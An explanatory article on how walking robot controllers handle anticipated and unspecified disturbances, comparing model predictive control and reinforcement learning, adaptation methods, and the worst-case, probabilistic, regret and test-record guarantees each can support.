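# Robot controllers under anticipated and unspecified disturbances: robustness, adaptation and what each can guarantee

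## How a walking robot is controlled and what can disturb it

A walking robot moves on legs, usually four (a quadruped) or two (a biped, or a humanoid if it also has a torso and arms). Its controller is the software that reads the sensors and sets the motors many times a second, keeping the robot upright and moving it where an operator or a navigation program directs. Designers build a controller on assumptions about such things as the robot's weight, the grip of the floor and the strength of the motors. A disturbance is anything that makes the robot move differently from how it would if those assumptions held, such as a shove, a load on its back, a slippery floor, a sensor error or a broken part. Whether the designers foresaw a disturbance is a separate question from whether the controller changes while it runs, though the two are easy to confuse. Both affect what a buyer, an operator or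 a regulator can rely on once the robot is at work.

Four-legged robots are used mainly for inspection, according to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026). ANYbotics' ANYmal works in offshore oil and gas facilities, and Boston Dynamics' Spot works in mines and energy plants, including nuclear ones. Quadrupeds also monitor construction sites, and RIVR has delivered parcels and food to homes with a human operator sharing control. Boston Dynamics has deployed more than 2,000 robots, including its wheeled warehouse robot Stretch, according to The Robot Report (2026). Reading gauges is a typical job for Spot, and the company has added Google's Gemini model for this task, according to Automation World's *Boston Dynamics and Google Bring Gemini AI to Spot Robot* (2026).

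### One control cycle

The A1, a 12-kilogram quadruped made by Unitree, is a convenient example because *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) reports most of the numbers in its control loop. Each leg has three motors. Encoders measure the angle and speed of all twelve joints, an inertial measurement unit in the trunk measures roll and pitch, and a sensor in each foot detects contact with the ground. A hundred times a second, the policy, which is the function that turns sensor readings into motor commands, receives these 30 numbers, the previous command, and eight numbers that summarize conditions such as load and friction. This policy is a small neural network that outputs twelve target angles, one per joint.

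A simpler rule then converts each target angle into a torque, the turning force at the joint:

torque = Kp × (target angle − measured angle) − Kd × joint velocity

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint toward the target, and the second like a damper that resists motion. *GaitSpan* (2026) describes the same rule as common practice for humanoids. On the A1, Kp is 55 and Kd is 0.8. Suppose the target is 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) ahead of the joint, which is turning toward it at 2 radians per second. The spring term gives 55 × 0.2 = 11 newton-metres and the damper term subtracts 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the controller commands 9.4 newton-metres from the motor.

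The joint does not normally reach its target. If a knee needs 11 newton-metres to hold up its share of the robot at rest, the rule supplies that torque only while the knee is 0.2 radians short of its target. If an added load demands another 5.5 newton-metres, the knee sags until the gap is 0.3 radians, unless the policy moves the target. By setting a target angle, the policy is therefore in effect commanding a force. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, stress that this differs from the position control of ordinary industrial robots, which stiffly follows a planned trajectory.

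The torque rule also runs faster than the policy. In an example from Ha and colleagues, the policy runs at 50 cycles a second and the rule at 1,000, so the rule recomputes the torque twenty times for each new target. If someone kicks a leg, the rule applies a restoring torque within about a millisecond, before the policy has processed any reading of the kick. Policies that output torques directly have to run at about 1,000 cycles a second themselves.

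Every motor has a maximum torque, even when the formula gives a higher value. *Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies* (2025) reproduces this in simulation by clipping each torque at the actuator's limit. If the limit were 20 newton-metres, the torque from the A1's spring would stop increasing once the gap reached 0.36 radians.

### Why legs are a hard case

The A1 has 18 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, but only 12 of them have a motor. The other six are the position and orientation of the trunk. The motors can move the trunk only indirectly, through the reaction of the ground on the feet. The ground can push on a foot but cannot pull it, and friction limits the sideways force.

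Contact also switches on and off with every step. Wensing, Posa and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization-Based Control for Dynamic Legged Robots*, describe the resulting dynamics as a hybrid system, in which one set of smooth equations holds while the same feet stay in contact and another takes over when a foot lands or lifts. If the model treats foot and floor as rigid, the foot's velocity jumps to zero at landing. A foot that lands a few milliseconds early therefore changes the robot's equations earlier than the controller had planned for. Frey and colleagues put the vertical ground force on a running quadruped at up to three times its body weight.

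Early walking machines kept their centre of mass above the area between the feet on the ground, so they could stop mid-stride without falling. In faster gaits, the centre of mass leaves this area and the robot topples a little during each step until the next foot lands. The standard simplified model, the linear inverted pendulum, treats the robot as a mass at constant height *h* above a foot. The mass accelerates horizontally away from the foot at (*g*/*h*) times its horizontal offset, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, so it speeds up as it drifts. For a dog-sized robot with *h* = 0.3 metres, an offset of 2 centimetres from a standing start grows to about 17 centimetres in half a second if no foot moves. A humanoid with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres would take just under 0.9 seconds to drift as far. The policy on the small robot, running at 50 cycles a second, can act 25 times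 in that half second.

For the same reason, a walking robot cannot simply be switched off. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*, Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026) added an emergency stop button to their quadruped, which has driven wheels for feet, for tests on public roads. Pressing the button makes the control software set the commanded velocity to zero, whereas cutting the motor power would have let the robot collapse.

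### Planning with a model and training in a simulator

Two families of controller dominate. Model predictive control (MPC) carries an explicit physical model on board and plans with it. In the general form that Wensing and colleagues set out, the program searches for the torques and ground forces over the next stretch of time that minimize a cost, such as energy use or distance from a desired motion. The solution must satisfy several constraints:

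- The motion obeys the equations of the robot's mechanics.
- Feet do not sink into the floor, and their sideways force stays within what friction allows.
- Joints stay within their range and motors within their torque limits.

The robot carries out the beginning of the plan, takes new readings and solves the problem again. Solving the full problem takes too long for a moving robot. Matsuzawa and colleagues note that the computation tends to grow with the cube of the number of variables, so doubling the variables takes eight times as much computation. Engineers therefore simplify the problem, for instance by planning with the inverted pendulum or by fixing the order of footfalls beforehand. The plan then doesn't account for anything the simplified model omits.

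Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes how Spot runs several MPC controllers in parallel and uses a scoring function to pick the best output. The company reports a mean time between falls of hundreds of hours. That figure is an average over the ground its robots happened to walk on, so a buyer can't assume it holds on an oily deck. Running the controllers in parallel uses computing power and energy, and changing the scoring function to fix one kind of failure can make the robot perform worse in other situations.

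Reinforcement learning (RL) does its heavy computation before the robot walks. A simulator, a program that calculates how a virtual copy of the robot moves under given torques, runs the policy through many trial walks. After each control step, a formula called the reward scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected total score over a walk. Kumar and colleagues rewarded forward speed up to 0.35 metres per second and subtracted nine penalties, including ones for mechanical work, hard landings and slipping feet. With the penalties at full strength from the start, training produced a policy that stood still, because the penalties for moving the joints outweighed the reward, so they began with weak penalties and gradually strengthened them. Training took about a day on a desktop computer and covered 1.2 billion control steps, equivalent to more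 than four months of walking at the A1's 100 steps a second. On the robot, the finished network needs only one quick calculation per control step.

A reward formula can produce behaviour that its designers did not want. Ha and colleagues report that in one widely used simulated humanoid, a reward for forward motion often produces a gait unfit for any real machine, in which the joints vibrate at high frequency while the body glides along. Changing the goal after training is also awkward. *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes that policies trained on a reward remain tied to it, whereas MPC uses a cost that the engineer states explicitly.

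Researchers call the usual RL training algorithms "model-free", which Ha and colleagues think is misleading because the simulator is a physical model. An MPC controller uses its model while the robot walks, whereas training builds the simulator's assumptions into an RL policy's weights. Either can therefore fail under disturbances that nobody considered beforehand, as Fey, Li and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Learning-based Framework to Adapt Legged Robots On-the-fly to Unexpected Disturbances*. Commercial robots also combine MPC and RL, as Spot's software has done since release 4.0, according to Boston Dynamics' *Reinforcement Learning with Spot*.

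The simulation gap, often called the sim-to-real gap, is the difference between the simulated robot and the real one. Motors respond differently as they warm up, messages between parts of the hardware arrive with irregular delays, and real feet are soft where most simulators assume rigid ones. Frey and colleagues also name conditions that simulators still handle poorly, such as ground that deforms and feet that catch in vegetation. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (Miller, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap by computing statistical distances between data from the physical Spot and from its simulation. Engineers narrow the gap by measuring the real motors and copying their behaviour into the simulator, and by domain randomization, which varies quantities such as friction and load at random during training.

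### Where disturbances enter and how long they last

In outline, a walking robot's mass times its acceleration equals the sum of motor forces, ground forces and gravity. A disturbance can add a force to this equation, change one of its terms, or corrupt the readings and commands the controller works from.

**Outside forces** are the most obvious kind of disturbance. In *PACE*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a 0.48-second sideways push of 80 newtons on the Lite3, an 11.6-kilogram quadruped walking at 1 metre per second. The force was about 70 percent of the robot's weight and, unopposed, would have left it moving sideways at 3.3 metres per second. All four controllers tested recovered between 72 and 300 milliseconds after the push ended.

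**The ground** affects how much force the feet can transmit, and when. Kumar and colleagues wrapped the A1 robot's feet in plastic, and it crossed an oiled plastic sheet in 90 percent of runs. They also tested it on a memory-foam mattress, where the foot sinks before the foam pushes back, and on downward steps, which it couldn't see because it had no camera.

**The robot's body** can change, most often through a load. In the same study, the A1's factory controller carried more than the advertised 5 kilograms, but as the load increased the robot began to sag and eventually fell. Fey and colleagues loaded the Mini Cheetah, a small quadruped from MIT, with a box of water, which is harder to carry because its weight shifts with every step.

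**Motors** weaken, overheat or fail. When Matsuzawa and colleagues drove their wheeled quadruped for long periods with the manufacturer's controller, some motors overheated and shut down. The group traced the heat to the hips, which gradually spread outward as the robot rolled and had to carry more load. A policy that lifted the feet at regular intervals reduced the load on the hips, and the robot completed an outdoor route of about 2.8 kilometres without any motor shutting down from overheating.

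**Sensor noise** can make a robot fall even when nothing has touched it. Han and colleagues trained one version of their controller to use accelerations calculated from the differences between successive velocity readings. This calculation magnifies noise. An error of 0.01 radians per second between two readings 3 milliseconds apart becomes an acceleration error of more than 3 radians per second squared. The real Lite3 robot quickly lost its balance and fell when it ran this version.

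**Commands** can also be disturbances if they go beyond what the controller was designed for. Han and colleagues trained policies on commanded speeds of up to 1 metre per second, then commanded 2 metres per second in simulation. Under their comparison policy, the robot fell repeatedly at first, although it was undamaged and the floor was flat.

These disturbances also differ in how long they last. The 80-newton push is over in 24 policy cycles at 50 cycles a second, so whatever will counter it must already be in the controller when it starts. A payload or a snapped part stays, which leaves time to gather data and adapt if the robot survives the first second. Heat builds up over a long drive and then suddenly stops a motor, so a short acceptance test could miss the problem. The sloshing water never settles, so a correction that suited the last step may be wrong for the next.

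Sensor readings do not always show which disturbance is present. The knee in the earlier example needs 11 newton-metres and rests 0.2 radians short of its target. A payload that adds 5.5 newton-metres to the torque needed increases the gap to 0.3 radians. A motor that has dropped to two-thirds of its strength has the same effect, because the rule must command 16.5 newton-metres to get 11. The encoder at that joint gives the same reading in both cases. Han and colleagues avoid having to identify the cause by combining loads, shifts of the centre of mass, weak motors and outside forces into one estimated torque per joint and correcting for the total. That may be enough to keep the robot walking, but the operator still has to find out whether to remove the load or replace the motor.

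## What makes a disturbance anticipated or unspecified

A controller's design set is all the conditions, with their ranges, that its designers included in the model or the training simulator. A disturbance is anticipated if it falls inside the design set and unspecified if its size or kind puts it outside. The same disturbance can therefore be anticipated for one controller and unspecified for another on the same robot. A vendor's statement that a robot tolerates motor faults is of little use unless the vendor also lists the motor faults in the design set and their ranges.

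### The design set as a family of simulations

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, put the idea formally. Let *s* stand for the robot's state (its joint angles, speeds and tilt) and *a* for the command to the motors. A transition function T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) gives the probability that the next state is *s*′. A heavier robot or a slicker floor has a different T. The simulator has adjustable physical quantities, which together form a vector ξ (the Greek letter xi), and each setting of ξ produces its own transition function T_ξ. Before a simulated walk, the training program draws ξ from a probability distribution p(ξ). The design set is every transition function that such a draw can produce:

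design set = { T_ξ : p(ξ) > 0 }

The real robot in its surroundings also has a transition function, T_real. If T_real belongs to the family, the disturbance is anticipated. Because of the simulation gap, in practice T_real counts as belonging if it is close to some T_ξ. One measure of closeness is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two transition functions assign to the same event. Dai and colleagues use it to define the error of a learned model.

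For the Lite3 quadruped, Han and colleagues varied eight quantities, including added mass (−1 to 3 kilograms), friction coefficient (0.1 to 1.25) and motor strength (80 to 120 percent of normal). Five of the eleven conditions in their main simulated comparison fall outside these ranges: payloads of 5, 8 and 11 kilograms, and two cases with the centre of mass shifted 2 centimetres along the body, where the range stopped at 1 centimetre. The other six are at the limit of a range, with the centre of mass shifted 3 centimetres sideways or the motors at 80 percent strength.

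In four of those six conditions, only the motors on one side or at one end of the robot are weak. These four belong to the design set if the simulator draws a separate strength for each motor, but not if it draws a single strength for the whole robot, even though each motor's strength is in range. A buyer given a table of ranges should therefore ask which quantities vary independently.

The shape of the training distribution p(ξ) matters as well as its limits. Training raises the average score over p(ξ), so rare conditions have little effect on the policy. If eight quantities vary independently and uniformly over their ranges, all eight fall in their worst tenth at once in, on average, one draw out of 100 million.

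### Five cases

The simplest case is a value inside its range, such as a 2-kilogram load on the Lite3. A controller can still behave badly within the range. Dai and colleagues trained one biped policy on loads of up to 20 kilograms, but under a simulated 15-kilogram load it walked on its knees, which they scored as complete failure.

A listed quantity can also go beyond its range. The same group's narrower policy, trained with loads of −1 to 3 kilograms, failed every real trial with a 15-kilogram load on a 19-kilogram biped. Han and colleagues also trained with at most 3 kilograms, yet the Lite3 carried 11.5 kilograms, nearly its own weight. Four feet are easier to balance on than two, and the Lite3's torque correction can keep working past 3 kilograms as long as the motors have torque to spare. *ADAPT* (2026) reports a milder test on a humanoid, which was trained with pushes of up to 40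 newtons and evaluated with pushes of up to 60. The limits in these three tests were 5, 3.8 and 1.5 times those in training, so a claim that a controller works outside its training range should state how far outside.

Some conditions are not on the list, but the listed quantities can imitate their effects. Han and colleagues trained only on flat ground, and the real Lite3 then walked down 16-centimetre steps and over gravel. No value of mass or friction represents a step, but when a foot meets the floor late, the trunk tips, as it does under an off-centre load. Foam can have a similar effect. Formally, T_real lies outside the family, but at each moment some T_ξ predicts nearly the same next state, perhaps with a different ξ each time. A policy that responds well to the imitation may then respond well to the real condition. Nobody can tell from the list of ranges which conditions a policy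 will handle this way, so someone has to test them.

Other disturbances change the structure of the equations. No setting of mass, friction or motor strength describes a quadruped with a missing leg. A sloshing load is a subtler example, because the trunk's next movement depends on the water's position and speed, which *s* does not include. Dai and colleagues point out that when the true dynamics lie outside the simulator's equations, tuning the simulator's parameters cannot fix the error, even with more data.

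A change of structure can still be anticipated. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) describes training a policy for sudden loss of power at a joint, where the motor stops producing torque. In effect, such training adds an on-off entry to ξ for each motor.

Finally, a sequence of values can be new even when every value is in range. Suppose a robot steps from dry concrete, with a friction coefficient of 1.0, onto oil at 0.15. Han and colleagues' range covers both. But if a simulator holds friction constant during each walk, training includes walks on each surface and never a step from one to the other. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which covers policies that must work in new conditions without further training, formally defines the "context", its equivalent of ξ, as constant within an episode, meaning one simulated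 run.

Designers can include mid-run changes in the design set. In *Saving the Limping*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) locked a randomly chosen joint at a random moment in each simulated walk, so their design set covered when a joint locked as well as which one. But ten levels of friction at each of ten footfalls make 10 billion possible sequences, which is one reason to train a second program to search for the harmful ones.

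A limit on how fast a disturbance can change covers many timings without listing them. Han and colleagues' estimator, which reduces all disturbances to one torque per joint, has an error bound that relies on such a limit. If the true disturbance changes by at most *r* newton-metres per second, the estimation error eventually falls to *r*/*L* or less, where *L* sets how fast the estimator reacts. The group uses *L* = 1, so a disturbance that grows by 2 newton-metres per second can leave an error of up to 2 newton-metres. The bound doesn't cover a part that snaps, because the torque then changes instantly and no finite *r* is large enough.

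### What changes while the robot runs

Apart from the design set, controllers also differ in what changes in them once the robot is walking, with three possibilities.

- Nothing changes. A model predictive controller belongs here even though it replans many times a second, provided that its model of the robot stays the same.
- An internal estimate changes. In history-based adaptation, the network's weights are frozen, but its estimate of present conditions follows the recent sensor readings and commands.
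- The policy, the model or the choice of gait changes, using data from the robot itself. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, had a damaged six-legged robot try out gaits until it found one that worked.

The survey of zero-shot generalisation counts a frozen network with memory as adaptive, because the same current reading can lead to different commands depending on what came before. It also notes that an operator might prefer frozen weights because checking a policy is expensive, and the operator would probably have to verify and audit it again after each update.

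Each answer can go with either kind of disturbance, which gives six combinations:

| What changes at run time | Anticipated disturbance | Unspecified disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Dai and colleagues' biped policy, with training loads up to 20 kg, carrying 15 kg (on its knees) | Fey and colleagues' original controller, with no water in its model, carrying a box of water |
| An internal estimate, with frozen weights | Liu, Zhang and colleagues' quadruped policy, with joint locks in training, walking with a locked knee | Han and colleagues' quadruped, with at most 3 kg in training, carrying 11.5 kg |
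| The policy, model or choice of gait | Retraining for a load that a broad range already covers, to remove excess caution, as Dai and colleagues propose | Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot finding a new gait after losing a leg |

It is tempting to say that robust controllers deal with anticipated disturbances while adaptive ones deal with unspecified disturbances. Both halves are wrong.

A fixed controller can cope with a disturbance that nobody specified. The Mini Cheetah could walk with a box of water on its back using its original controller. When Fey and colleagues disturbed it with sudden sideways commands, the sloshing made the robot sway, and it fell in one of three tests. That is a poor safety record, but the robot stayed up in the other two tests without any change to the controller.

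An adaptive controller may adapt mostly to anticipated disturbances. History-based adaptation usually learns its estimates from simulated walks, with the simulator's settings as the correct answers, so it learns to recognize the design set. Fey and colleagues observe that it works well only if the real conditions resemble those in training.

*Saving the Limping* tests this directly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave two policies for the A1 quadruped the same kind of adaptation, based on the latest 50 sets of readings, or about one second. Both policies trained with varied friction, load and motor strength, but only one trained with locked joints. On the real robot, the group locked the knee in software and, separately, with a 3D-printed rod. The policy without lock training lasted on average 5 percent of a 20-second run with the software lock and 35 percent with the rod, while the other lasted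 the full time in both tests. The ability to adapt therefore did not make up for leaving locked joints out of the design set. With a locked hip, however, both policies lasted the full 20 seconds, so a fault outside the design set can be harmless.

### The argument against lists of failures

If listed failures are so much easier to survive, engineers might simply keep extending the list. Cully and colleagues argue that this cannot work for complex robots. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

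1. Robots that work outside factories will sooner or later suffer damage.
2. The usual way to recover is to diagnose the damage and then run a plan that engineers prepared for it.
3. Diagnosis works only for failures that the engineers anticipated, and each type of failure needs its own plan.
4. Engineers cannot foresee every failure.
5. Some damage will therefore get a wrong diagnosis or have no plan, and recovery will fail.

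The fourth premise is hard to dispute. Fey and colleagues also call it infeasible to anticipate every disturbance, and simple counting supports them. Verma, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots*, count the damage classes for a robot with *n* limbs and *k* types of damage, allowing at most two damaged limbs and one type per limb:

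D = 1 + *k* × *n* + *k*² × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

With six limbs and two types of damage, D is 1 + 12 + 60 = 73. If any number of limbs may be damaged, the total is (1 + *k*)ⁿ, or 729. With five types of damage, it rises to 46,656, but a leg that has lost a third of its length and one that has lost half would still count as the same damage.

The third premise is weaker, because a single plan can serve many failures. Verma and colleagues trained a network on simulated robots to classify damage by comparing the robot's sensor readings with those of a healthy simulated copy. A single walking policy then takes the damage class as an extra input and adjusts its gait, so nobody has to write 73 plans. Han and colleagues' estimator doesn't use damage classes.

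Verma and colleagues' classifier still has to choose from its list, so it mislabels new types of damage. Newer fault-tolerant controllers have a similar limit. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) evaluates a quadruped policy with no failure and with failure of the left front leg, the left hind leg, or both hind legs. Since the robot is symmetrical, the results for the left legs should carry over to the right. The tests don't cover failure of both front legs, or of one front leg and the diagonally opposite hind leg. *FT-WBC* (2026) states more generally that preparing for predefined faults does not fully deal with failures outside the training distribution.

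The argument still shows that no list of damage is complete, but not that lists fail often. How often they fail depends on how common unlisted damage is, for which Cully and colleagues give no figure, and on whether a response to listed damage also works for unlisted damage. Sometimes it does, as when Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained with one locked joint at a time and the real A1 still walked forward with several locked at once.

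Trial-and-error learning doesn't need a list of possible failures, but it still relies on prior assumptions. Before deployment, Cully and colleagues' program used a simulation of the undamaged robot to build a library of about 13,000 gaits. The engineers chose to sort these gaits by the share of time each leg spends on the ground. The search also assumes that similar gaits perform similarly, so when one gait does badly, the program lowers its predictions for the gaits near it.

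Any of these assumptions can fail. The library may hold no gait that suits the damage. A cracked leg might bear the load of one gait but give way under a slightly higher load, so two neighbouring gaits would perform very differently and the search might miss the good one. The survey of zero-shot generalisation notes that, for learning in general, it is easy to construct cases where training is no guide at all unless some assumption connects the training conditions to the new ones.

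However, these assumptions concern what the robot can do, whereas a list of failures covers what can break. A gait that barely uses the middle left leg may work whether that leg has lost its foot, its motor or its connection to the body, so one gait in the library can cover many failures, including some that no engineer thought of. The robot also measures how well each gait it tries works on its damaged body and corrects the simulator's prediction, while a plan chosen after a wrong diagnosis may have no such check.

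The reply shows that the learner needs weaker assumptions than the list of failures does, but not that the learner has no limits. The learner relies on a list of responses instead, and an operator can reasonably ask what is on it, just as they would ask a conventional supplier which faults the robot can diagnose.

### Is a locked knee unspecified after training on random bodies?

Very broad training makes the boundary of the design set harder to find. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robot bodies, with large variations in inertia, control gains and joint limits. They then locked a real quadruped's knee mid-walk, which they describe as "not a part of training", by overwriting the joint's target angle with a fixed value. The robot learned to walk on its other three legs.

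There is a good case that the design set included a locked knee anyway. A joint limit is an angle that the joint cannot pass, so a joint whose upper and lower limits nearly coincide is locked. *Saving the Limping* simulates locks by replacing the joint's normal limits with a narrow band around its current angle. If the 100,000 bodies included some with one very stiff knee, the policy trained on something close to a locked knee.

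The paper gives no numerical ranges for the joint limits, so it is unclear whether training covered a locked knee. If every knee in training could bend through at least 60 degrees, for example, a locked knee would be far outside the training range, even though joint limits were among the quantities varied. If all four knees of a body shared the same limits, no quadruped in training had one stiff knee and three free ones.

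The timing of the knee lock also counts against treating it as anticipated. In the paper's formal set-up, the robot's body stays the same for a whole episode, even when the episode contains several attempts at walking, so a knee that bends normally and then locks would be a new sequence. However, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal also mention heavy disturbances during training runs, without saying whether these included changes to joint limits. They also state that three-legged robots are outside their design space, and the lock forced the quadruped to balance on three legs.

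On this evidence, the locked knee is best classed as unspecified. It is still close to the design set, much closer than the same paper's test of cutting off the robot's lower legs. The result is evidence that broad training can extend to nearby faults, but it is far from proof that the policy can handle any damage. To settle the classification, a regulator would need to know the narrowest range of any knee in training, whether the legs varied independently, and whether joint limits ever changed during a walk.

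## What a guarantee about a controller asserts

A guarantee about a controller is a statement about the robot's future behaviour that follows from stated assumptions. To use one, a buyer needs to know which cases it covers and what must be true for it to hold. A supplier can show that a locked knee lies inside the design set without stating what the robot will do when a knee locks. The robot may stay up every time, nine times in ten, or only after it has fallen and learned from the fall. Robotics papers offer four main kinds of guarantee, often alongside test records, which are not guarantees.

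| Kind | What it asserts | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | The robot stays within stated limits under every disturbance in a set | The real disturbance lies in the set |
| Probabilistic | Over new conditions from the same source, the failure rate is at most a stated figure | Conditions at work come from the same source as those in training or testing |
| Asymptotic | The error eventually vanishes as time or data increase | The real system fits the assumed equations, and the robot keeps running meanwhile |
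| Regret | The total cost stays close to that of the best fixed choice in hindsight | The robot can carry on after a costly mistake |
| Test record | The robot succeeded in *k* of *n* past trials | Nothing, since it covers only the past |

### One unknown number

A system with a single unknown number is enough to compare these kinds:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t)

Here x(t) is the error at step t, such as how far the trunk leans from upright, and u(t) is the controller's correction. Without correction, the error is multiplied by *a* at each step, so it halves when a = 0.5 and triples when a = 3. A disturbance changes *a* to a value the designer does not know.

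If the controller applies the fixed rule u = −1.5x, then x(t+1) = (a − 1.5)·x(t), so the error shrinks exactly when *a* lies between 0.5 and 2.5. This is a worst-case guarantee because it holds for every *a* in that interval and every starting error. At a = 2.3, each step leaves 80 percent of the error, while at a = 2.6 the error grows by 10 percent per step. The guarantee can also cover pushes: if *a* lies between 0.7 and 2.3 and pushes add at most *w* to the error at each step, the error eventually shrinks to about 5*w* or less.

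In lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the goal is again a controller that works for every member of an uncertainty set, but for much more general systems. Guo calls this robust feedback in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* and describes the set as a ball of known size around a known model.

The rule u = −kx works for *a* between k − 1 and k + 1. Changing the multiplier k moves this interval but doesn't widen it, so no rule of this form works for every *a* from 0 to 4.

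A controller that measures *a* can cover that range and more. After one step it has x(0), u(0) and x(1), from which it calculates a = (x(1) − u(0)) / x(0). It then sets u(1) = −a·x(1), which makes the error zero at the next step. Suppose a = 3, the error starts at 0.8 and the controller uses the 1.5 rule for its first step. The correction is −1.2 and the new error is 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2. The controller then calculates a = (1.2 + 1.2) / 0.8 = 3, and a correction of −3.6 removes the error. This works for any *a*, provided that x(0) is not zero and nothing else affects the error.

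Noise, such as a push of size *w* during the first step, shifts the measured *a* by w / x(0). With a push of 0.1 and a starting error of 0.8, the measurement is off by 0.125, which the next correction can tolerate, but with a starting error of 0.01 it is off by 10. A nearly balanced robot therefore gets little information about how it would fall. Guo points out that the noise-free case is trivial and that some theorems on what no feedback rule can do require noise.

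When measurements are noisy, a controller can still combine many of them, and the usual theorem is then asymptotic. In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) study a method that fits a simulator's settings to data recorded on the real system, and prove that the fitted settings converge to the true ones as the data grow. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the real system matches one of the simulator's possible settings, so it covers only anticipated disturbances. Convergence alone also doesn't guarantee that the estimate will be good enough in time to keep a robot upright.

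Regret compares a controller's total cost with that of the best fixed multiplier chosen in hindsight. Suppose each step costs x², with *a* = 3 and a starting error of 0.8 again, and no noise. The best fixed multiplier is 3, which gives errors of 0.8 and then 0, for a total cost of 0.64. The controller that had to measure *a* had errors of 0.8, 1.2 and 0, for a total cost of 2.08. Its regret is the difference, 1.44, which stays the same however long it runs. Over 1,000 steps, that averages 0.00144 per step.

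In harder problems, researchers try to prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average regret per step still approaches zero. Zhou, Zhang and Tzoumas (2025), in *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control*, prove such a result for a quadruped controller tested in simulation. They compare it with a controller that knows the unknown forces in advance, a stricter standard than the best fixed choice.

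A bound that keeps average regret low can still allow falls. Suppose each fall adds 100 to the regret and the proven bound on regret after *T* steps is 10√T. The bound is 1,000 after 10,000 steps, which allows ten falls, and 10,000 after a million steps, which allows a hundred. The permitted rate of falls is then ten times lower, but someone may have had to pick the robot up a hundred times.

### The same system with a weak motor

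So far the correction could be any size. Now suppose the motor can only deliver corrections between −2 and 2. With a = 3, the strongest correction turns a positive error x into 3x − 2, which is smaller than x only if x is below 1. The same holds for negative errors, so no controller can bring the system back from an error of size 1 or more.

Two controllers start from an error of 0.8, which is inside that limit. One has the correct value of *a* from the beginning, and the other uses the 1.5 rule until it has measured *a*.

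| Step | Error with *a* known | Correction | Error with *a* measured | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | −2 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −1.2 | 1.2 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | −2 |

After its first step, the second controller has measured *a* exactly. It correctly calculates that it needs a correction of −3.6, but the motor can deliver only −2, so the error grows from then on. To recover, the controller needed to start correcting the error during the first step, which it used to learn *a*.

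Measuring *a* still helps for milder disturbances. From a starting error of 0.8, the fixed rule brings the error back to zero for *a* between 0.5 and 2.5. The controller that measures *a* does so for *a* between about −1.77 and 2.85, and the controller that has *a* from the start does so between −3.5 and 3.5. Measuring *a* worked for every value without the motor limit, but with the limit it raises the upper end of the range only from 2.5 to 2.85.

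The regret of 1.44 calculated earlier assumed a motor of unlimited strength. With the motor's limit included, the second controller's error keeps growing, and its regret grows without bound. In the lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (2003) lists as a basic fact that feedback systems with unstable components are only locally stable, meaning that the controller can recover from some starting states but not all. Stein's example is balancing a broomstick on one's hand, which is harder with a shorter stick because it topples faster.

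A walking robot topples in a similar way. For the dog-sized robot in the inverted pendulum example, the growing part of the drift increases by about 12 percent each policy cycle, at 50 cycles a second. Waiting two or three cycles for an estimate therefore does little harm, but waiting 25 cycles, or half a second, may be too long. A buyer of an adaptive controller should ask how long it takes to adapt and how large a disturbance the robot can survive in the meantime.

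### What a test record supports

A real robot's success rate is usually estimated from trials, often very few. Suppose a robot stays up in five out of five trials with a locked knee. If the trials are independent and its true success rate is *p*, the chance of five successes is p⁵, which is about 5 percent at p = 0.55. The result is therefore still reasonably compatible with a robot that falls in almost half of such trials.

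If the robot succeeds in four of the five trials, the one-sided 95 percent Clopper–Pearson lower bound on its success probability p is 0.34. At that value, the chance of at least four successes, 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵, is 5 percent.

| Result | Lowest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 13.5% |
| 4 of 5 | 34% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 99.7% |

The Mini Cheetah's trials with sudden sideways commands and a box of water on its back belong in the top row. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives a lower bound of 83.2 percent on the success rate instead of 86, because it uses a two-sided 95 percent interval, which leaves only 2.5 percent on each side. Suppliers' figures are comparable only if they use the same type of interval.

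When no trial fails, the highest compatible failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. A thousand trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.3 percent. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Similarly, if falls occur at a constant rate, showing a mean time between falls above 500 hours takes about 1,500 hours without a fall.

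The 95 percent means that if many teams ran such tests and each calculated a bound with this method, at least 95 percent of the bounds would hold. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, define confidence this way and note that robotics researchers commonly evaluate a policy with fewer than 50 runs. In *HAF-VLA* (2026), a study of humanoid control, each method had ten real runs per task, and a success rate of 30 percent had an interval from 11 to 60 percent.

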